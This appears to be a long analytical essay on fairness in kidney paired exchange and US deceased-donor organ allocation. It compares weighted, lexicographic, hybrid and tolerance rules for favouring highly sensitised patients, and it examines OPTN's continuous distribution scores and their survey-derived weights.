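Knowing the spread of utilities lets a planner avoid divisive options. One of Ge and colleagues' measures subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from average utility. Suppose one policy gives 70% of people a utility of 1 and the other 30% a utility of −1, while a second gives everyone 0.3. The first policy has the higher average, 0.4, but its standard deviation is about 0.92. If the multiple is more than about 0.11, the second policy scores higher. The survey does not supply this multiple, so the planner has to choose it.

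Freedman and colleagues asked each person 28 questions, so their data contained information about who agreed with whom. The pooled fit discarded it.

### Giving some respondents more weight

A planner can also protect minorities by giving some respondents extra influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise total satisfaction while guaranteeing every respondent a minimum level. They prove that this is the same as maximising a weighted sum in which anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum gets extra weight.

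A natural minimum is that nobody should be worse off than if the planner tossed a coin for every choice. In Feffer and colleagues' model, this means the result must agree with each group at least half the time. The 30% minority at 150 degrees agrees with the majority on only about 17% of choices, so to reach half it must win 40% of the disputes. That is up from 12.5% and exceeds its share of the population.

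Wojtowicz and colleagues applied such minimums to 2,387 people's preferences about answers from language models. Without them, some people did worse than they would have under coin tosses. Raising the minimum protected these people but lowered average satisfaction, mostly because of the few whose preferences were hardest to accommodate. A small group with extreme views could therefore have a large effect on the weights.

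This kind of protection suits a chatbot's users better than respondents to a kidney survey, because users receive the chatbot's answers themselves. A respondent who thinks heavy drinkers should come last does not lose a kidney when the exchange ignores that opinion. Giving this respondent extra weight because their satisfaction would otherwise be low raises Dworkin's objection again, since it treats a preference about how other people are treated as a claim of the respondent's own.

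Asking some people more questions may be easier to justify than giving them extra votes. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a limited number of questions among people when an AI system guesses the remaining answers. Its method asks more questions of people whose answers the system predicts badly, and of any group the planner chooses to favour. In one of its settings, a person whose answers are predicted with an accuracy score of 0.6 has about 2.7 times the priority of someone at 0.8, if one more question would improve both scores equally.

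When 20% of the comparisons had real answers, this setting closed 75–86% of the gap between language models trained only on the AI's guesses and models trained only on the true answers. The preferences in that test were synthetic, so Ding and colleagues have not shown that the method would work as well in a survey of the public. Even if it did, it would give the planner a more accurate picture of a minority's views but no way to settle disputes between the minority and everyone else.

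### Majority views in a tie

None of these methods depends on whether the planner sums the weights or uses them only to break ties. But a majority's view can reduce the number of transplants in a run only if the weights are summed.

Using the weights only to break ties does not make them representative. In a one-for-one tie between a 30-year-old heavy drinker and a 70-year-old who rarely drank, both otherwise healthy, the rule always chooses the younger patient, even though 109 respondents preferred the older one. It would make the same choice if a single official had written the ranking. The rule also does not correct for who answered the survey.

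Still, the fairer but riskier methods are relatively safe to use for breaking ties. A randomly chosen respondent might think one patient more important than ten others, and under the weighted-sum rule this could lead to nine fewer transplants. Breaking a tie can't reduce the number of transplants, because the tied matchings are equally large. The main objection to random dictatorship, that one person's view might do great damage, is therefore much weaker when that view is used only to break ties.

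But sharing influence fairly among respondents does not give patients equal chances. Only 14 of the 289 respondents chose the least popular patient over the most popular one. If a randomly chosen respondent decided each tie between two such patients, the less popular patient would win about 5% of the time. That reflects the survey, but a coin toss would give the same patient a 50% chance.

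## Hard-to-match groups and rules that limit the loss

Freedman and colleagues' weights reflect which patients respondents favour. A planner can also give extra weight to patients who are at a disadvantage in the exchange. The usual example is highly sensitised patients. Doctors measure sensitisation with a score from 0 to 100 that estimates the percentage of donors whose tissue a patient's antibodies would attack. Exchanges commonly call patients who score 80 or above highly sensitised.

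Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2014), in *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange*, report that about 17% of adults on the US waiting list for a deceased donor's kidney were highly sensitised, compared with roughly 60% of patients in the national exchange run by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS). Highly sensitised patients have antibodies that make them more likely to be incompatible with their own donors, and so to need an exchange, but also less likely to get a kidney through it. Their median wait on the national list is about three times that of less sensitised patients.

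Maximising the number of transplants tends to leave out highly sensitised patients. Suppose a pool contains 50 donors with a suitable blood type. A patient with a score of 20 can accept about 40 of them, but a patient with a score of 98 can accept about one. The software can usually fit the first patient into a large matching in many ways. The second patient depends on a single donor, and gets no transplant if giving that donor's kidney to someone else allows more transplants overall. Breaking ties in favour of sensitised patients helps only those who belong to at least one of the largest matchings.

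### Two ways to favour a group

Dickerson and colleagues propose two rules that go further. Let H(M) be the number of highly sensitised patients that a matching M helps, and L(M) the number of other patients. The first rule, weighted fairness, multiplies the group's benefit by 1 + γ, where γ is a number that policymakers choose:

maximise (1 + γ) H(M) + L(M)

The second rule, lexicographic fairness, guarantees the group a fraction α of the most it could receive. If H* is the largest number of sensitised patients that any matching can help, the planner solves

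maximise H(M) + L(M) over those matchings M for which H(M) ≥ αH*

Suppose a pool allows three matchings.

| Matching | Highly sensitised | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 13 |

Under weighted fairness, A wins if γ is below 1, B if γ is between 1 and 4, and C if γ is above 4. Under lexicographic fairness, H* is 10. The planner chooses A if α is at most 0.6, B if α is above 0.6 but at most 0.9, and C if α is above 0.9.

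Lexicographic fairness uses two programs, like Freedman and colleagues' tie-breaking rule, but in the opposite order. Their rule maximises the total first, so it always chooses A. In lexicographic fairness, the first program finds the most matches the group could have, and the second maximises the total. If α is 1, matching one more sensitised patient outweighs matching any number of others.

*Fairness-Aware Kidney Exchange and Kidney Paired Donation* (Zhang, Dai and Li, 2025) states the second rule as a minimum number of sensitised patients instead of a fraction. A number is easier to explain, but it may be impossible to meet. If the minimum is five and a run can match at most three sensitised patients, no matching satisfies the rule.

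The price of fairness measures what such a rule costs. It is the share of the total that the planner gives up:

price of fairness = (largest total − total under the fair rule) / largest total

Choosing B instead of A reduces the total number of transplants by 15%, and choosing C reduces it by 35%. These percentages count only the net loss. B provides three fewer transplants than A overall, with six fewer for patients who are not highly sensitised and three more for those who are.

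### Why the loss looks small in theory

Dickerson and colleagues prove that in a standard random model of a very large exchange, the price of fairness is at most 2/33, or about 6%, even if sensitised patients have strict priority. The model has no altruistic donors and gives every patient and donor a random blood type. Tissue incompatibility then rules out a fixed share of the remaining donors for each patient.

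The proof shows that the planner can include nearly every sensitised patient without losing a transplant. The only exceptions are patients with type O blood whose donors have type AB. Including one of them means replacing a three-way swap with a two-way swap, which loses one transplant. Patient 4 in the earlier pool of four pairs is one of these patients. In that small pool, the swap loses a third of all transplants, but such pairs are rare in the large model. The figure of 2/33 assumes that 22% of people have type AB blood. With the US figure of about 4%, the bound falls to about 1.5%.

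In *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange*, McElfresh and Dickerson (2017) add altruistic donors to the model and find that this does not raise the bound on the loss. The loss is zero when there is more than one altruistic donor for every eight pairs, but in practice there is often less than one for every hundred.

These results depend heavily on the size of the pool. In a pool with 10,000 suitable donors, a patient with a sensitisation score of 98 could accept about 200 of them, giving the planner many ways to include that patient. A real pool may offer only one. The proof also assumes that fewer than 40% of patients are highly sensitised, well below the 60% in the UNOS pool, although Dickerson and colleagues expect similar results when incompatibility is more common. On UNOS data, they found that the price of fairness was often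 far from zero.

### One patient against four

McElfresh and Dickerson show how badly both rules can do in a small pool. Suppose an altruistic donor can either give a kidney to one highly sensitised patient, whose own donor is compatible with nobody else, or start a chain that reaches four other patients. With γ = 4, the sensitised patient has a weight of 5 and the other four have a total weight of 4, so the planner chooses the sensitised patient and arranges one transplant instead of four.

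Lexicographic fairness leads to the same choice, and lowering α does not help. Since only one sensitised patient can receive a kidney, even a guarantee of 10% of the group's maximum requires that transplant. If the chain could have reached 20 patients, the loss would be 95%, and it approaches 100% as chains get longer. Weighted fairness can also cause a loss close to 100% if γ is large enough.

In *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange*, McElfresh, Bidkhori and Dickerson (2018) prove that under weighted fairness, the price of fairness is at most γ/(1 + γ) when each transplant counts equally before the extra weight. This qualifies McElfresh and Dickerson's earlier claim that weighted fairness makes no guarantees. No patient counts for more than 1 + γ, so a matching can have a higher weighted total than the largest one only if it helps at least 1/(1 + γ) as many people. With γ = 4, the loss can't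 exceed 80%.

A planner can therefore limit the loss to a share p by setting γ no higher than p/(1 − p). For a limit of 10%, γ can be at most 1/9, at which nine sensitised patients count the same as ten others. Such a small weight would often make no difference. By contrast, Freedman and colleagues' highest weight is 361 times their lowest, so summing their weights directly allows a loss of up to 99.7%.

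McElfresh and colleagues also calculate how large γ must be to guarantee the group a given share of its maximum. Suppose a run could help at most 10 sensitised patients, or at most 40 others. Guaranteeing kidneys for at least five sensitised patients requires a γ of at least 7, while guaranteeing a price of fairness below 20% requires a γ of at most 0.25. No single weight can guarantee both, although both may hold in a particular pool.

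### A rule that switches

McElfresh and Dickerson designed a hybrid rule that favours the group in some cases and maximises transplants in others. Policymakers choose a threshold, Δ, and the rule gives each matching the following score:

H + L − Δ, if L is more than Δ above H

2H, if H and L differ by at most Δ

H + L + Δ, if H is more than Δ above L

The planner chooses the matching with the highest score. When the two groups receive similar numbers of transplants, only the sensitised group's number affects the score. If several such matchings help the same number of sensitised patients, the planner chooses the one that helps the most other patients. When the groups' numbers are far apart, the score is the total number of transplants plus or minus a constant.

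The next table gives the scores for the three matchings from before.

| Matching | Sensitised / others | Score if Δ = 1 | Score if Δ = 4 | Score if Δ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 / 14 | 19 | 16 | 12 |
| B | 9 / 8 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| C | 10 / 3 | 14 | 17 | 20 |

The planner chooses A when Δ is 1, B when it is 4 and C when it is 8. A matching's score never differs from its number of transplants by more than Δ, so the chosen matching can have at most 2Δ fewer transplants than the largest one. With Δ = 4, the rule can lose up to eight of the 20 transplants, although here it loses three. When one sensitised patient competes against four others, the sensitised patient wins only if Δ is above 2.

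However, Δ limits the gap between the two groups, not the number of transplants lost by helping one of them. This matters when few patients are sensitised. Suppose one matching helps 5 sensitised patients and 90 others, while a second helps 15 and 79. The second helps three times as many sensitised patients with one fewer transplant overall. But with Δ = 10, the gap between the groups exceeds 10 in both matchings, so the rule compares totals and chooses the first. The rule guarantees that the loss will not be too large, but it may not favour sensitised patients even when doing so would lose very few transplants.

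### Results on real pools

McElfresh and Dickerson tested the three rules on 314 pools from the UNOS exchange between 2010 and 2016. They capped cycles at three pairs and tried several limits on chain length. They also varied the probability that each planned transplant goes ahead, from 10% to 100%, and measured benefit by the expected number of transplants.

When transplants were very likely to go ahead, even the largest loss in any pool was often below 30%. When the chance of a transplant going ahead was 80% or lower, the weighted and lexicographic rules reached their worst losses even at the lowest non-zero settings. Reaching a sensitised patient often takes a longer cycle or chain, which is more likely to fail. If each transplant has a 50% chance of going ahead, a three-way swap produces 0.375 transplants on average, compared with 0.5 for a two-way swap. McElfresh and colleagues report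 that failure rates exceed 50% in many cases, so low success rates are realistic.

With Δ at 10% of the largest expected total, the hybrid rule kept the loss within its guaranteed limit of 20%. Sensitised patients were worse off as a result, and in the worst pools with low success rates, none of them received a kidney. Lexicographic fairness with α = 0.1 always gave these patients at least a tenth of their group's maximum, but the largest loss grew steadily as success became less likely.

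These are the worst results among the 314 pools, so they do not show the typical loss under each rule. Losses were much smaller in denser simulated pools. The tests also treated each run separately. A planner who passes over an easy-to-match patient today may be able to match them in the next run, while a sensitised patient may have no other chance for years. The loss from prioritising sensitised patients would therefore be smaller over time than in a single run. McElfresh and Dickerson leave the long-term effect as an open question.

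### A tolerance for small losses

A simpler way to limit the loss is to let the weights choose among all matchings that are nearly as large as the largest. If Q is the largest possible number of transplants and d is the most that the planner will give up, the rule is

maximise Σ wᵢ bᵢ(M) over those matchings M for which Σ bᵢ(M) ≥ Q − d

This is the tie-breaking rule when d is 0 and the weighted-sum rule when d is as large as Q. A planner who already runs the two programs for tie-breaking needs to change only one number.

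The tolerance caps the loss directly, whatever the weights. With d = 1, the planner could choose the matching with 15 sensitised patients and 79 others, which the hybrid rule did not allow. If the exchange has no chains, a tolerance of three would be enough to include any one patient who could take part in a two-way or three-way swap, by the earlier result on the loss from including one patient.

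However, a small tolerance does not make badly scaled weights safe. In the pool of four pairs, d = 1 allows both swaps, and the published scores then lead to the loss of a transplant as often as under the weighted-sum rule. In a larger pool, such weights could cause the full permitted loss in every run. With a tolerance of one, the UK's four runs a year would lose at most four planned transplants in total, but a daily exchange could lose far more.

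The planner can avoid relying on the scale of the weights by applying criteria in order to the matchings within the tolerance. For example, the planner could choose the matching with the most sensitised patients and break any ties by choosing the largest. With d = 3, this rule selects B over A, and C is too small to qualify.

A tolerance can also make the choice between two matchings depend on a third that the planner rejects. Suppose the pool that allows A, B and C also allows a matching D, which helps 2 sensitised patients and 19 others. The largest total is now 21, so B, with 17 transplants, falls outside the tolerance. The planner switches from B to A, although neither has changed and D is not chosen. With a fixed weight, adding D could not cause a switch from B to A.

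Zhang and colleagues apply a tolerance to differences between groups rather than to the total. They focus on features such as sex and race, where the law may forbid discrimination. Pregnancy can cause sensitisation, so women may be harder to match than men. Suppose an exchange matches 20% of sensitised patients and 70% of others, regardless of sex. If 60% of the women but only 20% of the men are sensitised, the exchange matches 40% of women and 60% of men.

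Equalising these overall rates could put sensitised men at a disadvantage, because the exchange would have to match more sensitised women. Zhang and colleagues instead require women and men at each level of sensitisation to have similar average chances of a match. The planner holds a lottery among matchings and limits how much these chances can differ. One limit they suggest is 0.5 divided by the size of the smaller subgroup. With 20 sensitised men and 50 sensitised women, the average chances could then differ by at most 2.5 percentage points. In their simulations, relatively little efficiency was lost. But the condition does not help sensitised patients as a group, because an exchange could match none of them and still meet it.

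### Reserved shares

A planner can also use a reserve system, which divides the units of a good into categories, each with its own order of priority. The economists Pathak, Sönmez, Ünver and Yenmez proposed reserves during the COVID-19 pandemic as an alternative to ranking all patients on one scale. Aziz and Brandl (2021), in *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing*, explain that different categories can express different ethical principles.

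New York and Minnesota considered giving essential workers priority for ventilators in an influenza pandemic but dropped the idea, while Michigan adopted it, according to *Do Black and Indigenous Communities Receive their Fair Share of Vaccines* (2020). A single ranking makes this choice difficult. If essential workers come before everyone else, they could take every ventilator. If they receive extra points, the result depends on how many of them are ill and how sick the other patients are. In *Minimalist Market Design*, Sönmez suggests that the states could instead have given essential workers priority for only some of the ventilators and allocated the rest by medical score.

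The result depends on more than the size of the reserve, because some people qualify for more than one category. Suppose three of ten ventilators are reserved for essential workers. Four of the ten patients with the highest medical priority are essential workers, and three of those four are in the top seven. Several more essential workers rank below the top ten.

| Order of allocation | Essential workers who get a ventilator | Others |
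|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 4 | 6 |
| Reserved ventilators first | 4 | 6 |
| Unreserved ventilators first | 6 | 4 |

If the hospital allocates the reserved ventilators first, they go to three workers who would have received one anyway, and the reserve changes nothing. If it allocates the other seven first, three of those go to workers, and the reserve then helps three more. Sönmez warns that officials who overlook the order of allocation can cause unintended distributional effects.

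The paper on vaccines uses the second order. It considers reserving 20% or 40% of doses for people in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, in addition to any they receive under the ordinary federal priorities. If everyone in those neighbourhoods has had a dose, the remaining reserved doses go to other people, so the reserve doesn't leave doses unused.

Unlike vaccine doses, kidneys in an exchange are not interchangeable, so a planner can't simply set some of them aside. Guaranteeing a share of transplants is therefore closer to lexicographic fairness than to a vaccine reserve, and it can cause the same large loss in total transplants.

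### Asking for a limit instead of a weight

Dickerson and colleagues, like McElfresh and Dickerson, leave the settings of their rules to policymakers, but a planner could ask the public for them. Freedman and colleagues' survey provides none of these numbers and had no question about sensitisation.

| Design | What the public could set | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted fairness | How many other patients one sensitised patient is worth | How many transplants a run may lose |
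| Lexicographic fairness | The share of its maximum that the group must receive | How many transplants a run may lose |
| Hybrid rule | The gap between groups at which the rule switches | Whether the group gets help when it would cost little |
| Tolerance | The most transplants to give up in a run | What would justify giving them up |
| Reserve | The group's share of the units | The order of allocation |

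The tolerance is probably the easiest of these to explain for a kidney exchange. A survey could ask people how many out of 100 transplants they would give up to improve the chances of hard-to-match patients. The answers would be in transplants, so the planner wouldn't have to convert votes into amounts. The planner could use the median answer to guard against exaggeration. The hybrid rule's Δ would be much harder to ask about, because respondents can't tell from a gap between two groups how many transplants they would be giving up.

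People may still find it hard to choose a limit without knowing what the loss would achieve. Someone might give up three transplants if ten more sensitised patients received kidneys, but not if only one more did. A fixed limit of three transplants would allow both trades. To allow only the first, the planner also needs a weight for the group's benefit, so people must still be asked how much that benefit matters.

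The limit does reduce the harm from errors in that weight. Suppose a planner with a tolerance of three gives sensitised patients extra weight with γ = 2, and so chooses B. If respondents' true view was γ = 2 but a poor survey produced γ = 10, the weighted rule alone would choose C and lose seven transplants. With the tolerance, C has too few transplants to qualify, so the planner still chooses B. The tolerance gives less protection against a weight that is too low. With γ = 0.5, the planner would choose A, and three fewer sensitised patients would receive kidneys.

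For ventilators or vaccines, a reserved share may be easier to ask about than a weight, but respondents would need to see its effect. In the example with ten ventilators, a 30% reserve gives essential workers either 40% or 60%, depending on the order of allocation. A survey should therefore ask how many essential workers ought to receive ventilators in such a situation, and the planner can then choose the reserve and the order to match.

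## US organ allocation: a weighted score built with community input

The United States set out to replace ordered criteria for allocating organs from deceased donors with a weighted sum, and it asked several hundred people how large the weights should be. The OPTN board approved this approach, called continuous distribution, in December 2018, according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of US allocation systems. Lungs moved to the new system in March 2023, but plans for kidneys, pancreases and livers have stalled.

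The US score adds up the reasons for offering an organ to one candidate, such as how ill the candidate is and how long they have waited, whereas the weighted sum in a living-donor exchange is a total across patients. A single kidney or pair of lungs usually goes to one person, so the weights mainly affect who receives it, not how many people get transplants. They can affect the number of transplants indirectly, because an organ that spends too long in transit may go unused.

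### The case against sharp boundaries

US kidney policy sorts candidates into classes and offers each kidney to everyone in one class before moving to the next. Within a class, points decide the order, mostly for waiting time. Larkin and White, in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*, list the 12 classes for the fifth of kidneys that doctors expect to last longest. Children at hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital are in the third class. Children farther away are in the tenth, behind every adult inside the circle. A child at 249 miles therefore comes before medically urgent adults, while a child at 251 miles comes after adults who joined the list last month. (All distances here are in nautical miles.)

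Larkin and White (2022), in *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*, give this as the main reason for change. Nobody in a lower class can move ahead of anybody in a higher one, however much greater their medical need or however poor their chances of another offer. A composite allocation score removes the boundaries. Each candidate gets a rating for each attribute, usually between 0 and 1, and the score is

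Σ weight × rating × donor modifier

The donor modifier raises or lowers an attribute's importance for certain organs, and is 0 if the attribute should not count for an organ.

The kidney committee proposed a distance scale on which the rating falls from 100% at 50 miles to 85% at 250 miles and 25% at 500. If distance has a weight of 10 points out of 100, a candidate at 251 miles scores about 0.03 points lower than one at 249. Almost any other difference between the two candidates would outweigh that.

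This is a good argument for summing. The 250-mile line has no moral significance, and it seems unfair for a tiny difference in one attribute to outweigh large differences in all the others. The argument has less force against putting the number of transplants first, because the difference between 94 and 95 transplants is one patient's treatment, not an arbitrary point on a scale. Some boundaries may also be deliberate. For example, candidates whose antibodies rule out nearly every donor come first for kidneys because they may not get another compatible offer for years.

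### From judgements of importance to weights

OPTN collected people's views using the mathematician Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process. Participants compare two attributes at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

Suppose the attributes are medical urgency, difficulty of finding a match, and closeness to the donor. A participant considers urgency twice as important as difficulty, difficulty three times as important as closeness, and urgency six times as important as closeness. These answers are consistent, because 2 × 3 = 6. The weights are in the ratio 6:3:1, or 60%, 30% and 10%.

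A candidate with ratings of 0.5 for urgency, 0 for difficulty and 1 for closeness scores 30 + 0 + 10 = 40. A second candidate with ratings of 0.2, 1 and 0 scores 12 + 30 + 0 = 42 and gets the offer.

Most people's answers are not fully consistent. If the participant rates urgency nine times as important as closeness instead of six times, no weights fit all three answers, so the weights have to be a compromise. With three attributes, one way to calculate them is to multiply the numbers in each row of the table below, take the cube root of each product, and divide each root by the sum of the roots.

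| | Urgency | Difficulty | Closeness | Cube root of product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 9 | 2.62 | 64% |
| Difficulty | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 28% |
| Closeness | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 | 8% |

These weights reflect more than how many people agree, unlike the scores from Freedman and colleagues' survey. But they are calculated from numbers assigned to verbal ratings. In the lung exercise, 3 meant a "moderate" preference, 5 "strong" and 7 "very strong". Someone who strongly prefers one attribute to another may not think it exactly five times as important. If the square roots of the ratings were closer to what people meant, the consistent participant's weights would be about 47%, 33% and 19% instead of 60%, 30% and 10%.

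### Who took part and what they wanted

In the 2020 lung exercise, 196 people compared six attributes, taking eight minutes on average (Alcorn, 2020, *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*). Of the participants, 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients or recipients' relatives.

OPTN also hired the research firm RTI International to infer the weights implicit in the old lung policy from how it ranked candidates. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* argues that such weights are mainly useful for comparing what a policy does with what people think it should do. The table compares them with the answers from the exercise, the lung committee's answers and the weights in the composite score before a change in May 2026.

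| Attribute | Old policy | Participants | Lung committee | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7% | 18% | 27% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 10% | 25% |
| Age (under 18 or not) | 4% | 22% | 26% | 20% |
| Difficulty of matching | 5% | 18% | 10% (probably 19%) | 15% |
| Having donated an organ | – | 11% | 9% | 5% |
| Closeness to the donor | 81% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

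The committee's published column adds up to only 91%. The figure for difficulty of matching is probably a misprint for 19%, which would bring the total to 100% and the committee's three equity attributes to the 54% that Alcorn gives. The old policy's 4% for age favoured adults when the donor was an adult.

The groups disagreed on some priorities. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors, ranked previous living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Only the hospital professionals ranked urgency first. In a separate question about urgency and survival alone, members of the general public gave urgency 36% of the weight and hospital professionals gave it 56%. The lung score in use at the time gave it 67%.

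The kidney exercise was larger. Between 27 January and 23 March 2022, 431 people compared eight attributes, which make 28 pairs (Larkin 2022, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*). The attributes were the six from the lung exercise, plus waiting time and a "safety net" for people who need a kidney after a liver transplant. Participants ranked medical urgency (no longer being able to have dialysis) highest and closeness to the donor lowest. They preferred hard-to-match candidates to previous living donors and to people who had waited 10 to 15 years, but they were split between children and previous living donors.

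Larkin warns that the exercise was not a public opinion survey. OPTN offered it on its website and presented it at its own regional and committee meetings, so the participants were people who already followed transplant policy and chose to respond. About 65% worked at transplant hospitals, 10% were patients, and only 1%, or roughly four people, were classed as "general public/other". OPTN also calculated results with all six groups counted equally. This keeps hospital staff from dominating, but it gives each member of the smallest group about 65 times the influence of each hospital professional.

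Officials described the same results differently. Larkin's report in April noted variability in the weights between groups, while Larkin and White found "general consistency" in August. Both descriptions could be right if the groups largely agreed on how to rank the attributes but not on how much weight to give each. That would be enough agreement to break ties, but a composite score also depends on the size of the weights.

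Participants were supposed to imagine two candidates who differed only in the attributes in question, but their comments suggest that this was difficult. Several wanted to know the quality of the kidney before deciding whether distance mattered. One said it made little sense to compare children with candidates who had good survival prospects, because a child would be expected to survive longer anyway. If people favour children partly for this reason, a score that also gives points for survival counts expected survival twice.

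A reserve sets aside a share of the organs, whereas a weight adds to a candidate's score, so its effect depends on how many candidates have the attribute. Larkin and White explain that participants were told to ignore how common each kind of candidate was. Few candidates have ever donated an organ, so a large weight for prior donation changes few allocations, while the same weight for a common attribute could change most allocations.

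### Important over what range?

The old lung policy's 81% weight for closeness is misleading because it comes from comparing a candidate at the donor hospital with one 4,415 miles away, a journey that Alcorn notes might not be feasible. With more realistic distances, closeness still had the largest weight, but it was far less than 81%.

Any attribute measured on a scale has this problem. Suppose closeness is worth 10 points and the points fall steadily to zero at 5,000 miles. Every extra 100 miles lowers a candidate's score by 0.2 points. If the scale ends at 500 miles instead, an extra 100 miles lowers the score by 2 points, ten times as much, even though closeness has a weight of 10% in both cases. Participants therefore can't give a definite answer to whether urgency is more important than distance until they know which distances and levels of urgency to compare.

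OPTN ran into this difficulty during the kidney exercise. Four days after it opened, staff changed the description of a "very nearby candidate" to make clear that the other candidate was a very long flight away. People who had already answered may have imagined a much shorter journey.

In the lung exercise, participants weighed urgency against the chance of surviving at least one year after a transplant. One wrote that they would vote differently on longer-term outcomes, and another thought one year was too short. The later composite score gives up to 25 points for expected survival over five years, so each extra year adds 5 points. If the scale had covered only the first year, that year would have been worth all 25. Participants' answers about one-year survival therefore don't show how much five-year survival should count.

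### When another candidate reverses the order

The analytic hierarchy process has another well-known fault when planners also use it to rate the options. In its original form, the options' ratings on each attribute must add up to 100%. Suppose urgency and waiting time have equal weights. Candidate B is four times as urgent as candidate A, but A has waited three times as long.

| Candidates compared | A: urgency | A: waiting | A: average | B: urgency | B: waiting | B: average |
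|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20% | 75% | 47.5% | 80% | 25% | 52.5% |
| A, B and C | 11.1% | 60% | 35.6% | 44.4% | 20% | 32.2% |

B ranks ahead of A when they are the only two candidates. If candidate C, identical to B, joins the list, A moves ahead of both, although neither A nor B has changed. B and C now split most of the urgency percentage, while A keeps most of the percentage for waiting.

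OPTN avoided this problem by using the method only to weigh attributes. Candidates get their ratings from fixed scales, so a new candidate doesn't change anyone else's score. Adding an attribute requires new weights, but if officials shrink the existing ones in proportion, two candidates with the same rating on the new attribute stay in the same order. Fixed scales still need a stated range, so they don't remove the earlier problem.

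### Choosing weights by their results

Larkin and White say the committees used the survey weights as a guide and did not intend to copy them. The committees first asked the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses transplant data for OPTN, to simulate five policies. One was the current policy, and another used weights close to the participants' and committees' answers. The other three tested larger changes, such as raising the weight for transplant outcomes from 10% to 40% or the weight for closeness from 10% to 30%.

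Candidates whose antibodies rule out 98% to 100% of donors had lower transplant rates in every composite-score scenario than under the current policy, even though participants had put hard-to-match candidates near the top. Larkin and White report that sensitisation had a weight of 10% to 15% in these scenarios. The existing classes place many of these candidates ahead of almost everyone else, but in a sum, somebody with enough points for waiting time and closeness can overtake them. People can therefore give a group a substantial weight because they agree it is important, and still leave it worse off than under a strict order.

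Changing the weights had other unintended effects. More weight on closeness shortened journeys but made transplants less likely for highly sensitised candidates. Less weight on waiting time reduced transplant rates for Black candidates and people on dialysis for more than five years.

The kidney committee then worked in the opposite direction. It decided what results it wanted and looked for weights that would produce them. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a tool that used machine learning to predict the results of a policy quickly, and simulated more than 50,000 policies. The committee's aims included

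- keeping high priority for children, previous living donors and medically urgent candidates;
- equalising access across levels of sensitisation, with as much access as possible for candidates at 99.9% or above;
- avoiding any loss of access for candidates with type O or B blood;
- making racial, gender and geographic disparities no worse than under current policy.

These aims could not all be fully met at once, so the researchers tested the effect of the committee relaxing some limits. They allowed travel distances to rise by 10%, 25% or 50%, and transplant rates for candidates with the best expected survival to fall by 3% or 5%. Longer journeys reduced some disparities, and the lower transplant rates let people who had waited longer get kidneys sooner. In March 2023 the committee chose four policies for another round of simulation.

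Weimer (2025), in *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design*, concludes that the weights became design features more than statements of values. The committee still made value judgements when it chose its aims and decided how far each limit could be relaxed. These judgements are probably easier to discuss in public than the weights, because people can picture kidneys travelling 25% farther, whereas the effect of two more points for closeness depends on every other part of the score. But the 2022 exercise did not ask participants about such limits.

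This method also relies on the simulations. Larkin and White explain that these assume hospitals will keep accepting the same kinds of offers. If hospitals or the organisations that offer organs change their behaviour in response to the new score, the predicted results may not occur.

### The lung score in practice

Early studies of the lung score found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, according to *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026). However, candidates with type O blood were at a disadvantage because, as with kidneys, they can accept organs only from type O donors. To correct for this, OPTN changed the score in September 2023 to give type O candidates 5 points for blood type, compared with 2.24 for type B, 0.30 for type A and none for type AB.

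An attribute's effect depends on the shape of its scale as well as its weight. Blood type and sensitisation each had a maximum of 5 points. Type O candidates received all 5, but a candidate whose antibodies ruled out half of all donors received only 0.45, even though the two can accept a similar share of donors.

In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, documented a rise in organs going to candidates out of the order the policy required. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) reports that this rise correlated with the launch of the lung score, but the correlation does not show that the score caused it. The lung committee had proposed further help for type O candidates, but the board wanted the committee to deal with compliance first. On 20 November 2025 the board used its emergency powers to raise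 the weight for closeness from 10% to 15% and cut each of the other weights by one-eighteenth. The change took effect on 7 May 2026.

The new weights alone would have had a modest effect. Two candidates at the same hospital would stay in the same order, because all their other points shrink by the same proportion. But the board also approved a new distance scale. The next table compares the two versions using OPTN's published formulas.

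| | Before May 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness points at 400 miles | 8.4 | 12.75 |
| Closeness points at 1,000 miles | 7.2 | 3.75 |
| Points lost between 400 and 1,000 miles | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Advantage of type O over type AB | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The weight for closeness rose by half, but the penalty for being 1,000 miles away instead of 400 became about seven times as large. The penalty between 100 and 400 miles hardly changed. Suppose type O lungs become available and two candidates are identical except that one has type O blood and is 1,000 miles away, while the other has type AB blood and is 400 miles away. The type O candidate used to lead by 12.2 points to 8.4. The type AB candidate, who has many more possible donors, now leads by 12.75 to 8.5.

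Participants in 2020 had ranked closeness last, and the lung committee unanimously opposed the change. In a letter on behalf of patient groups, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) argued that out-of-order allocation of lungs had largely resolved itself. It also cited modelling that predicted more deaths on the waiting list, particularly among candidates hardest to match. Directors of lung programmes in California and Washington objected that the change would reduce access for patients in their states.

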